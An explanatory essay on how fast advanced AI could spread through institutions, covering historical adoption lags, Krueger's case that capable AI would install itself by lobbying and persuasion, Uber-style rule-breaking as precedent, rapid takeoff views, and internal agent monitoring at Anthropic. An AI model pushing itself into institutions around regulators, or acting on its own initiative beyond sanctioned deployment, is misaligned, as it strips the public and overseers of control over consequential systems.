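# Can Advanced AI Integrate Itself into Existing Institutions, or Go Around Them?

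## What is being asked, and why past technologies spread slowly

New technologies have usually taken decades to change how hospitals, power companies, businesses and governments work. Writers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will take as long. Some argue that a sufficiently capable AI would spread faster, either because it could do the work of fitting itself into an organisation or because it could get results without the organisation's help. Others, including those who call AI a "normal technology", answer that law, equipment and public consent would hold back even very capable systems, especially in safety-critical sectors, where errors can kill.

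The answer matters beyond business planning because legacy institutions, meaning existing organisations with their own rules, staff, equipment and legal duties, manage most of the large dangers people face. Armed forces and foreign ministries manage the risk of nuclear war. Health agencies, hospitals and vaccine makers deal with pandemics, and efforts to limit climate change depend largely on power grids, steelworks and the ministries that oversee them. If these institutions change slowly even after very capable AI exists, the dangers will persist in roughly their present form for years or decades, and the people who work on them should plan for that. If the institutions change fast, or if others can go around them, the dangers may soon look quite different. They may not be smaller, because the procedures that delay good drugs also keep bad ones off the market.

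### Terms

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes adoption from diffusion. Adoption is a person, team or firm's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider process through which its use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require new company structures, habits and laws. A hospital adopts a scheduling program when it signs the contract, but diffusion continues for years as other hospitals sign up and all of them rearrange their shifts around the program. The adoption lag is the time it takes for a capability, once it exists, to come into effective, widespread use.

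Part of that time goes on integration work, which means fitting a technology into an organisation. Someone has to connect the new system to the old ones, clean the data, train the staff and redesign the tasks. They also have to find out how the organisation really runs, which can be slow because, as the essay points out, much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit and unwritten.

Self-integration means that AI systems do this work themselves. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software and websites. Suppose a small plumbing firm gives one access to its email and accounts. The agent reads three years of invoices, finds that one customer always gets sixty days to pay, and asks the owner whether that should continue. It then links the bank account to the bookkeeping program and takes over the billing, all without a consultant or a training course.

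Bypass means getting a result without the consent or participation of the institution that would normally provide or permit it. A man who has a chatbot draft his will instead of paying a solicitor has bypassed the legal profession but not the court, which may still have to decide after his death whether the will is valid.

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and it was used to pump water out of mines. Two centuries later, horses still ploughed the fields, and only a very small number of American farmers had been ploughing with steam in 1900. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to the *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

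For much of this time, steam spread slowly because the engines were not yet good enough. Newcomen's machine made a back-and-forth stroke, which suited a pump but not a mill, and it burned so much fuel that it paid mainly where coal was cheap. James Watt and others later built engines that produced smooth rotary motion and used less coal. Locomotives needed high-pressure steam, because only a high-pressure engine was light enough to move itself. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated that steam added little to British economic growth before 1830 and that its effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention, once high-pressure engines had spread after 1850.

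Steam never became practical on most farms because the engines were too heavy for the soil. The shift away from horses came with the internal combustion engine, and even then it happened in stages. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes a long period in which individual farms used both horses and tractors, and attributes this largely to the technical limits of early tractors. It also analyses the shift as a decision about when to replace capital, and concludes that the shift came far sooner than most people had thought.

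The two hundred years between Newcomen's engine and the last plough horses are therefore a poor measure of how slowly people adopt new technology. An adoption lag starts when the capability exists, and for most of that period no engine could plough an ordinary field at a price worth paying.

### Electric motors

Factory electrification is a clearer case, because the motor worked long before factories changed. The economic historian Paul David made it the standard example of a technology that spread slowly. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but factory productivity did not jump until the 1920s.

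*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how power reached the machines in a steam-powered factory. One central engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

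Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Motors of that time had less than one horsepower, but from 1885 the inventor Frank Sprague sold stronger ones. Most owners then put an electric motor where the steam engine had stood. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the mid-1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance away, but the work went on as before. According to Devine, owners had practical reasons for keeping the shafts and belts. The shafts were already in place, manufacturers knew their faults, and adding a motor changed only the front end of the system. For plants that used a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper.

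The next step was "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. "Unit drive" followed, giving every machine its own motor and making the shafts unnecessary. Factory buildings changed only after that. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list the gains: walls no longer had to bear heavy shafting, so factories could be lighter and on a single storey; managers could place machines in the order of the work; and a firm could rebuild one department without stopping the rest. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that workers could now set the pace of work, which the steam engine had set in the old factories.

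Why did this take until the 1920s? David and Wright give several reasons, and only some of them concern habit or ignorance:

- Owners had plants built for steam or water power that still worked, and it did not pay to scrap them.
- Power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917. That depended on large new power plants and long transmission lines, and also on politics, because utilities first had to get out from under regulation by individual towns before they could run regional networks.
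- Industrial wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, after mass immigration from Europe had ended. Firms had a new reason to reorganise labour.
- Investment was strong in the 1920s, so companies were building new factories anyway and could design them around unit drive.

Once these conditions were all present, change was quick. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Productivity, measured as output relative to capital and labour together, had grown by less than one percent a year for about three decades. It then grew by more than five percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

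A faster learner might have worked out the single-storey factory design in 1890, but it would still have faced existing brick mills that were still usable and a power company accountable to the town council.

### How long the wait has been

Economists have tried to measure such delays across many technologies and countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn did the best-known work. They use "adoption lag" in a narrower sense than the one above, for the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Arrival lag is a clearer name for it. Records of first use are patchy, so they infer the date of arrival from the shape of the later growth curve. In simplified form the curve is

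*y = a + bt + c* ln(*t − v − D*)

where *y* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use (tonnes of shipping, say), *t* is the year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the arrival lag. The logarithm on the right rises steeply at first and then flattens. If growth in one country is still slowing sharply at a date when it has already levelled off in another, the technology probably arrived there later. For steam and motor ships the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

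Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied this to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years. In their 2008 draft, they put the average at 47 years and reported that a technology invented ten years later had, on average, a lag 4.3 years shorter. This trend was about as strong before 1950 as after it, so the acceleration began long before computers. The lags varied very widely, and the method often failed. Almost a third of the estimates were implausible, placing a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn set them aside.

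The newest figures come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), by economists at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The paper extends the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The overall average is 41 years, and averages for some individual technologies follow.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
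| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Arrival lags have clearly shortened, though some of the contrast depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. The starting point for solar power is a laboratory cell in 1954, and for electric cars it is a General Motors prototype. For 4G it is the commercial launch in Norway, when the engineering was already done, and the data include people who are within reach of a network but don't use it. Comparing the telephone with the internet is more informative than comparing solar panels with 4G.

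Generative AI has spread even faster. It had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. People could use it on the phones, computers and networks they already had.

After a technology arrives in a country, its use still has to spread, so Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), separately estimate how intensively each country uses it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. For inventions made before 1990, this gap tended to widen with newer technologies even as arrival lags shrank. It closes only for mobile networks. Early figures for generative AI show a similar difference between how many people use it and how much they use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites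 a study in which 40 percent of American adults used such tools in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

None of these studies measures the full time a technology takes to reach effective, widespread use. Factory electricity reached that point when the buildings changed, and a count of motors would not have shown it.

### Regulation, physical capital and legitimacy

Arguments that AI will spread slowly rest mainly on three constraints. Electrification involved at least two of them.

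Regulation causes delay because an organisation must show an authority that a technology is safe or lawful before using it, and gathering the evidence takes time. Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average from discovery to approval, according to WIPO, including the time to develop the plant and adapt it to local soils and pests. Farmers can adopt the crops much faster than that. Modified cotton reached 80 percent of cropland in roughly ten years in the United States and in five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. Some delay would exist even without regulation, because a hospital would still want to know whether a machine harms patients. The Knight essay argues that in high-stakes uses the limit on speed is safety itself, which regulation often enforces.

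Physical capital slows the spread of new technologies because buildings, machines and networks take time and money to build, and because owners keep the old ones as long as they are profitable. Among clean energy technologies, nuclear power took 20 years to reach one percent of the market in France, and direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took six decades. The delay varies with the size and cost of each unit and with how much new infrastructure the technology needs.

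Legitimacy is the acceptance, in law and in public opinion, that a person or body has the right to decide. It causes delay because people must agree to let a system act before its abilities can have much effect, and they may want years of experience first. *AGI is not a milestone*, which shares its authors with *AI as Normal Technology*, comes close to this idea when it separates capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) For example, however able an AI system is, it cannot do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people. The essay argues that society should not allow this, which is a moral judgement, and also predicts that it will not. That prediction depends on what voters, courts and hospitals will accept, which is harder to measure than an approval time or a construction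 schedule.

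## The argument that capable AI would install itself, and the replies

Some writers expect AI to differ from earlier technologies because a capable enough AI could do the work of installing itself. An electric motor could not redesign a brick mill that was still usable or argue with a town council that regulated the power company, but such an AI could do both kinds of work.

### Krueger's premises

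David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, makes the case most directly in *The real AI deploys itself*. He begins with the obstacles people usually cite. AI may need practice in the real world, businesses must learn to fit it into their work, leaders are slow to trust it, and regulation or bureaucracy may block it. Krueger agrees that these matter for current systems. His argument concerns what he calls "real AI", which would be at least as good as top human experts, and it runs roughly as follows:

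1. Skilled people can already reduce each of these obstacles a good deal.
2. The obstacles stay large because such people are scarce.
3. Real AI would supply their skills in bulk, as scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists.
4. Adopting it would bring a large competitive advantage, so somebody would put it to this use.

Krueger concludes that real AI could overcome the obstacles to adoption and spread extremely fast. Human scientists learn a lot from a few experiments because they think hard about which hypotheses to test, and real AI would do this at least as well. It could learn a job as a new employee does, by shadowing colleagues and asking about their work. The company selling it could send free AI consultants with a plan for the customer's business, then offer a month's free trial. Managers who hesitated would face a very good salesperson and soon see their rivals buying.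 AI lobbyists could use the same methods on politicians. Krueger cites as a precedent the ride-hailing company Uber, which broke laws to expand quickly and won so many customers that opposing it came to look like a losing move.

Real AI would also have advantages that no human team has. Transistors are more than a million times faster than neurons, copies of an AI can share what one learns, and millions of copies can coordinate. An AI company's plan or ordinary market forces would be enough to spread AI in this way without it escaping anyone's control, though Krueger does not rule out an AI acting on its own initiative.

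Much depends on the second premise. More experts help where experts are scarce, but some delays have other causes. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the enormous consequences of failing to modernise it are now plain. They class this as a problem that requires many parties to act together, and a few thousand more consultants seem unlikely to solve it.

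Opponents of a change could use AI too. A system that drafts a permit application in an hour can draft forty objections to it in the next. Krueger partly agrees, noting that people can work to add friction as well as remove it, as when a charity shows that a company is breaking the rules. He expects friction to grow as AI becomes more important, but he doubts that it will be enough, because AI companies get their technology before everyone else does.

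### A skilled immigrant or a new machine

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thinks AGI should be compared to skilled immigrants, not to steam engines and electric motors. In a passage that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that AGI could join an economy at once by doing the same things that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants do. A new machine needs people to buy it and people who know how to use it, whereas a skilled immigrant applies for jobs that already exist, learns the details from colleagues, and may start a company if nobody is hiring. If AGI resembles the immigrant, the adoption lag could be weeks or months.

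Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a system in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His "drop-in remote worker" is an AI that a firm could hire like a remote employee and that would learn the job from documents, colleagues and practice. He thought it might arrive before firms had finished the tedious work of integrating weaker models, in which case AI's economic effect could jump suddenly.

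Patel argues that such a worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the firm's other AI workers. Hiring people is also risky, because an employer can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones. With AI, a firm could run another copy of a system it had already vetted.

The immigrant comparison is awkward for the argument, because immigrants need visas and many need licences. In the United States, a surgeon trained abroad has usually had to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before operating, however good the surgeon was at home. Skill can quickly get an immigrant a job that is open to anyone, but the wait to work in a safety-critical sector may have little to do with skill.

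The independent writer Gwern Branwen explains the contrast between machine and immigrant using the economic distinction between complements and substitutes. A complement makes workers more productive and spreads only as fast as they learn to use it, but a substitute replaces them, so the employer only has to decide to adopt it. Illustrators may spend decades learning Photoshop's features, but Branwen, who had been asking artists about decorative capital letters for a website, stopped the night image generators became good enough. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Branwen adds that an AI may be highly capable yet of little use to a particular person until it can replace that person. Slow early uptake would then be a poor guide to later uptake.

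Even if AI quickly takes over existing jobs, most of the gain may come later. The mill in Taftville replaced its old power source with an electric motor, and its looms went on working as before. An AI that took over a clerk's job might similarly leave the forms, approvals and departments around it unchanged. Krueger would answer that the AI could also plan the reorganization. That is plausible for a private office, whose owner can order the change, but less so for a ministry whose procedures are written into law.

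### Is slow uptake a sign of missing ability?

Patel rejects the idea that AI is already very capable and firms are just slow to use it, calling it "cope for missing capabilities". He sees support for his view in the AI companies' revenues, which were tiny compared with the wages of the world's knowledge workers.

Patel illustrates the missing ability with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks the reply missed what makes human workers valuable. They don't need one special training program for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. They learn such things as they go, which AI researchers call continual learning, and a typical job involves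 a hundred of these tasks a day. Patel thinks AI companies would not pay so much to train models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets if they expected the models to learn on the job.

If Patel is right, today's slow adoption is weak evidence for either side, because nobody has yet tried to install the kind of AI that Krueger describes. But people sometimes don't use the capabilities available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than one percent of its users used them on any given day. They cite this to show that deployment, which makes a capability available, differs from diffusion. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced software that chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This gives some support to Krueger, because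 use rose without users learning anything new, once the software took over a step that most of them had never taken.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gives more weight than Patel to how a firm is run. In Sana's *Ethan Mollick*, a podcast episode from 2026, he describes AI systems that can already work for hours at a time but are strong at some tasks and weak at others. He urges leaders to experiment instead of treating AI as just another IT project, and expects an organisation's design to help determine whether AI produces better work or a lot of useless output. On this view, two firms with the same model could fare very differently, and a lack of capability would not explain the difference. At a webinar in April 2026, Stefano Puntoni, also of Wharton, and Thomas McKinlay of the research newsletter Science Says argued that the bottleneck had moved from what AI agents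 can do to whether people are willing to use them, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology*.

Branwen suggests telling the two explanations apart by asking whether you could hand the task to a person who worked for free, communicated only by email and had amnesia. If you could not, the difficulty has nothing to do with whether the intelligence is artificial or human. In 2024 Branwen tried to apply this to a short essay on why cats bite people who are stroking them. Several language models gave feedback that added less than five percent to the value of the piece, which Branwen put at about $100. Branwen thought the models could probably have written it if they had been able to search the writer's notes, imitate the house style and insert the text in the right file, but all of that would have meant rebuilding the way the writer worked.

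Branwen's test assumes the limitation that Patel says AI has, because a helper with amnesia cannot learn on the job. If the helper had a memory and a month in the office, many more tasks would be worth handing over. The example is therefore compatible with Patel's view, and it also shows how much firms must reorganise until AI can learn on the job.

Branwen also describes an obstacle that no amount of learning removes. Employees will obstruct a human analyst as readily as an AI if their careers depend on certain data going unread or their department is defending its territory. Krueger's consultants could be brilliant and still never receive the password. Branwen expects that new organisations may have to replace the old ones, painfully and over decades. Strong competition could speed this up among private firms, particularly if AI helped to found the new ones. But competition will not replace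 a tax authority, because a country normally has only one.

### Limits outside the AI

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into stages. Researchers develop methods, companies turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit. They argue that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

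Krueger says that copies of an AI could share what they learn. But in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for complex tasks, AI may have to learn separately in each organisation, because so much of what matters there is unwritten. Privacy could also limit sharing, since a copy that has spent a year in one hospital may have learned a great deal about its patients that the hospital is unwilling or not allowed to pass on to the next.

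Learning by doing is also slow wherever mistakes are dangerous or expensive. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because each step onto harder roads had to be safe. Travel agents and customer service departments face a milder version of this problem. Nobody wants to pay for the thousand wrong bookings an AI agent might learn from. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and several co-authors proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to let an agent work alone. An agent that is right 98 times out of 100 may be fine for drafting letters but useless for running payroll, depending on what the two errors are.

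Narayanan and Kapoor often find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technology had already made them fast. The real bottlenecks tend to be external, such as regulation. In law and in science, competition may also absorb the gain. For example, if opposing lawyers can each write ten times as many pages, they do not settle the dispute any sooner.

The hardest limit is on experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to keep restricting. Krueger accepts that regulation could prevent dangerous or unethical experiments, but he thinks a better scientist would need fewer experiments. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because cleverness can reduce the number of experiments, but those that remain still need permission and time.

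### A worked example

Suppose a water company needs ten years to bring in a new control system. It spends six years on integration work, such as connecting the pumps, cleaning the records and training the staff, and the other four on trials, permits and building. Each step has to wait for the one before, so together the steps form the project's critical path, the sequence that determines how soon it can finish.

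Now let AI do the integration work 100 times faster. Six years become 0.06 years, or about three weeks, and the whole project takes 4.06 years. It finishes about 2.46 times as fast. If the integration took no time at all, the other four years would remain, so the gain could never exceed 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5 times. In general,

*gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With *p* at 0.6, raising *s* from a hundred to a million lifts the gain only from 2.46 to 2.5. The speed of transistors is therefore not much help once integration is quick. Increasing *p*, by finding ways to speed up more of the project, helps far more.

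The gain also depends on whether the steps can overlap. If the company could run its trials, obtain permits and build during the six years of integration, the project would take six years to begin with. AI would then cut it to four, a gain of only 1.5 times.

Krueger would not accept that the last four years are fixed. Suppose trials take two of those years, permits one and building one. If better experiments halved the trials, skilled applications and lobbying cut the permits to three months, and better planning cut the building to nine months, the total would fall to 2.06 years, making the project nearly five times as fast as it was originally. These fairly modest cuts to the slow steps would save more time than any further speedup in integration could. How realistic they are depends on the step.

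A cleverer test can sometimes replace a trial. To learn how concrete will stand up to many winters, engineers repeatedly freeze and thaw samples in a laboratory. An AI might invent many more such shortcuts, but whoever approves the concrete would still need evidence that each laboratory test predicts what happens outdoors.

Permits depend partly on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI could still persuade managers to buy useful products, since doing so is not against their interests. The prediction matters more for employees asked to help automate their own jobs, and for officials who would be blamed for an accident. Uber's success is a limited precedent because its drivers already had cars and passengers could judge the service for themselves before the law caught up.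 Uber did much worse with driverless cars and had to sell that division. Narayanan and Kapoor count its lax approach to safety among the reasons.

Building runs into shortages of materials and power. A reader raised scarcity in the comments on Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, and Byrnes replied that people or AGIs would redesign products around any part that ran short. He added that brains show human-level computing needs nothing rarer than sugar, water and oxygen, and that solar panels on open land can supply electricity without a grid connection. The reader answered that the slowest input still sets the pace, and that switching to a different kind of computing, for example, would probably involve a lot of work that has to happen in sequence. A redesigned product needs a prototype, a test and a factory, and these steps add to the total time.

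### What both camps agreed in November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor looked for common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. That scenario describes AI automating its own research and soon reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every cognitive task. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. The article's central concept is strong AGI, which is AI that learns, adapts, works on its own and coordinates at least as well as top humans in virtually every task.

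Both sides agreed that AI before strong AGI is a normal technology. When it automates one task, people move to another, and another part of the process becomes the bottleneck. Industries hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build the necessary interfaces and routines. Both sides also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. By definition, it would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no obvious place to go and fewer bottlenecks would need them.

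The *AI 2027* team qualified this, saying that AI may stop behaving normally somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans at many jobs well before it can do nearly all of them. The joint description also said that AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods. That already looks dated, since in 2026 Mollick described systems carrying out tasks that last several hours.

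Both sides thought that even in 2029, AI might not be usable in safety-critical sectors that need very high assurance, because a system can do well on average and still fail worse than any human would. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making, so both would oppose an AI installing itself in one today.

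Krueger's "real AI" is very close to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor have already granted much of his conclusion for AI defined that way, but they dispute that anyone can build such a system first and release it afterwards.

### Can strong AGI come out of a laboratory?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the joint statement that strong AGI is a property of a system and its environment together. They do not expect researchers to reach it by enlarging language models in a laboratory, because it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace of progress. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their case, identifies a key assumption that each step of progress has to wait until people widely use the previous one. The reasoning is that getting good at solving problems requires access to real ones, which come up in workplaces at their own pace.

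If that is right, most of the adoption lag falls before strong AGI arrives. By the time AI could match the best people in hospitals and ministries, it would have been working there for years, and those institutions would have spent that time adjusting to it. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicts that AI companies will automate their own research and that capabilities will accelerate inside those companies before most institutions encounter the results.

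Byrnes holds a more extreme version of the laboratory view. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the danger comes from a different kind of AI, which learns as the human brain does. Today's language models get most of their power by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more. By analogy, he guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* assumes millions. In calendar time, it could take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all. Training runs might last a couple of weeks. He thinks such AI probably won't be deployed before it becomes superintelligent, so nobody would have had the chance to learn from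 its use.

Byrnes claims that such a system could learn a trade very fast, though it would not start out knowing every one. For example, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked, but know more than an expert after a day of reading and trying out the code. This example suits his argument because almost everything about cryptocurrency is on the internet. Even a fast learner would have to observe the unwritten habits of a particular ward, which are not online. His estimate also rests on a theory of intelligence and an analogy with chess, and the kind of AI it describes was still hypothetical when he made it.

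Byrnes is closer to the sceptics on language models, which he expects to remain everyday productivity tools. He argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that training a model to imitate people cannot teach it to keep learning as people do. He called this a narrow point, since engineers might add some other mechanism for learning.

People at the AI company Anthropic were more hopeful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel, writing in December 2025, expected a first version of continual learning within a year or so but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He expects AGI within a decade or two, and he expects later progress to come mainly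 from AI agents doing jobs and bringing what they learn back to a shared model. This is a feedback loop with the real world, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but millions of copies would run it at once.

So how much experience an AI needs matters at least as much as whether it needs any. A reader of the joint statement asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they really thought it extremely unlikely that AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from ten examples instead of ten thousand. If ten were enough, a few weeks in each workplace might suffice, and the feedback loop would cause much less delay. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly improves itself.

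### Forecasts of the gap between AGI and wide use

Few writers have given numerical estimates of how long institutions would take to use AGI once it existed. The blogger Scott Alexander did in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs, which is a lower bar than strong AGI, and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. The "diffusion gap" is the time between AGI's arrival and the point when AI does half of those jobs. He also estimates how long after AGI's arrival AI would reach two further milestones.

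| From AGI until | 25 percent chance of less than | 50 percent chance of less than | 75 percent chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure given |
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

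Alexander estimates a diffusion gap of ten years, starting from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. The gap could be shorter because AGI could organise its own diffusion. A firm that buys computers needs an IT department and security experts, but AGI could do their work, train the staff, and start connecting itself to the firm's systems the day after the contract was signed. He thinks this would outweigh the other considerations once AI became superintelligent.

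Regulation accounts for almost all of the probability he assigns to a gap of more than ten years. Even so, he expects AI to succeed first in jobs that need no government approval, and governments to then permit it in other jobs because of that record. He notes that regulation has delayed the driverless taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

The diffusion gap measures knowledge work, so it can close while much stays the same. AI could be doing half of all office jobs while the average hospital still has its old equipment and the average reactor is still waiting for a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor do not divide the time in this way, but they expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

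Alexander's last row also contains a version of their argument. New technology usually comes from many people tinkering with what they already have. If each advance takes more than a year to reach enough of those people, no intelligence could fit a century of advances into one year. He doubts that the limit is firm, because technological progress has already sped up enormously since ancient times.

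In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. His median estimate is that AI will surpass human geniuses four years after AGI, while his median for the diffusion gap is ten years. So in most of the futures he considers, organisations would still be learning to use human-level AI when much more capable systems already existed.

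## Companies: AI-written code at the AI labs and hired engineers elsewhere

Organisations already differ widely in how quickly they adopt AI. The companies that build it are among the fastest, and by the autumn of 2026 AI was writing most of their code. They were also hiring human engineers to go into other businesses and make the models work there.

### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, its engineers each added over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) takes both figures from the amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

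Such figures depend heavily on which code one counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was already writing 90 percent of the company's code. It put the AI share of merged code, meaning code added to the shared codebase, at roughly 50 percent across the company. The share came closer to 90 percent only with everything useful included, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. By mid-2026 Anthropic put the share of merged code at over 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so the share has risen a lot even on the stricter count.

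Producing more code does not speed up progress by the same amount. In mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before, but its staff estimated that their output had risen only about fourfold. In its risk report that August, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

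Amdahl's law shows how code output can rise 45-fold while research speeds up less than twofold. If AI made coding 45 times faster and research overall less than twice as fast, coding took up at most about half of the original working time. The true share could well be lower or higher, because some of the extra code is probably work nobody would have bothered with before.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent. Soni (2026), in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, writes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the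 work measured. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the 26 percent is a self-assessment, though the company planned to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month. Software screened every action before an agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions in the month, that comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. Even the company that made the agents had to build a system to supervise them before it could use so many.

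### Human steering at Google

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, found in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes this finding, also concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research and development from end to end.

The 88 percent is compatible with Anthropic's 90 percent because the two companies counted different things. If an engineer tells an agent which fault to fix, rejects its first attempt and accepts the second, the agent has written every line, but a human has steered the change. Google has also published a company-wide figure for authorship, which is closer to Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in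 October 2024, and that developers then review it.

An experiment by three Google employees gives an idea of what the reviewers do. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how they left the model to work on a software toolkit for 11 hours without supervision. It had to find what made the program slow by tracing causes across nearly 800 files. In the morning, engineers who knew the toolkit still had to decide which of the model's changes were good, and they kept two and rejected four. One of the two cut the time the program took to prepare a long session by about 40 percent.

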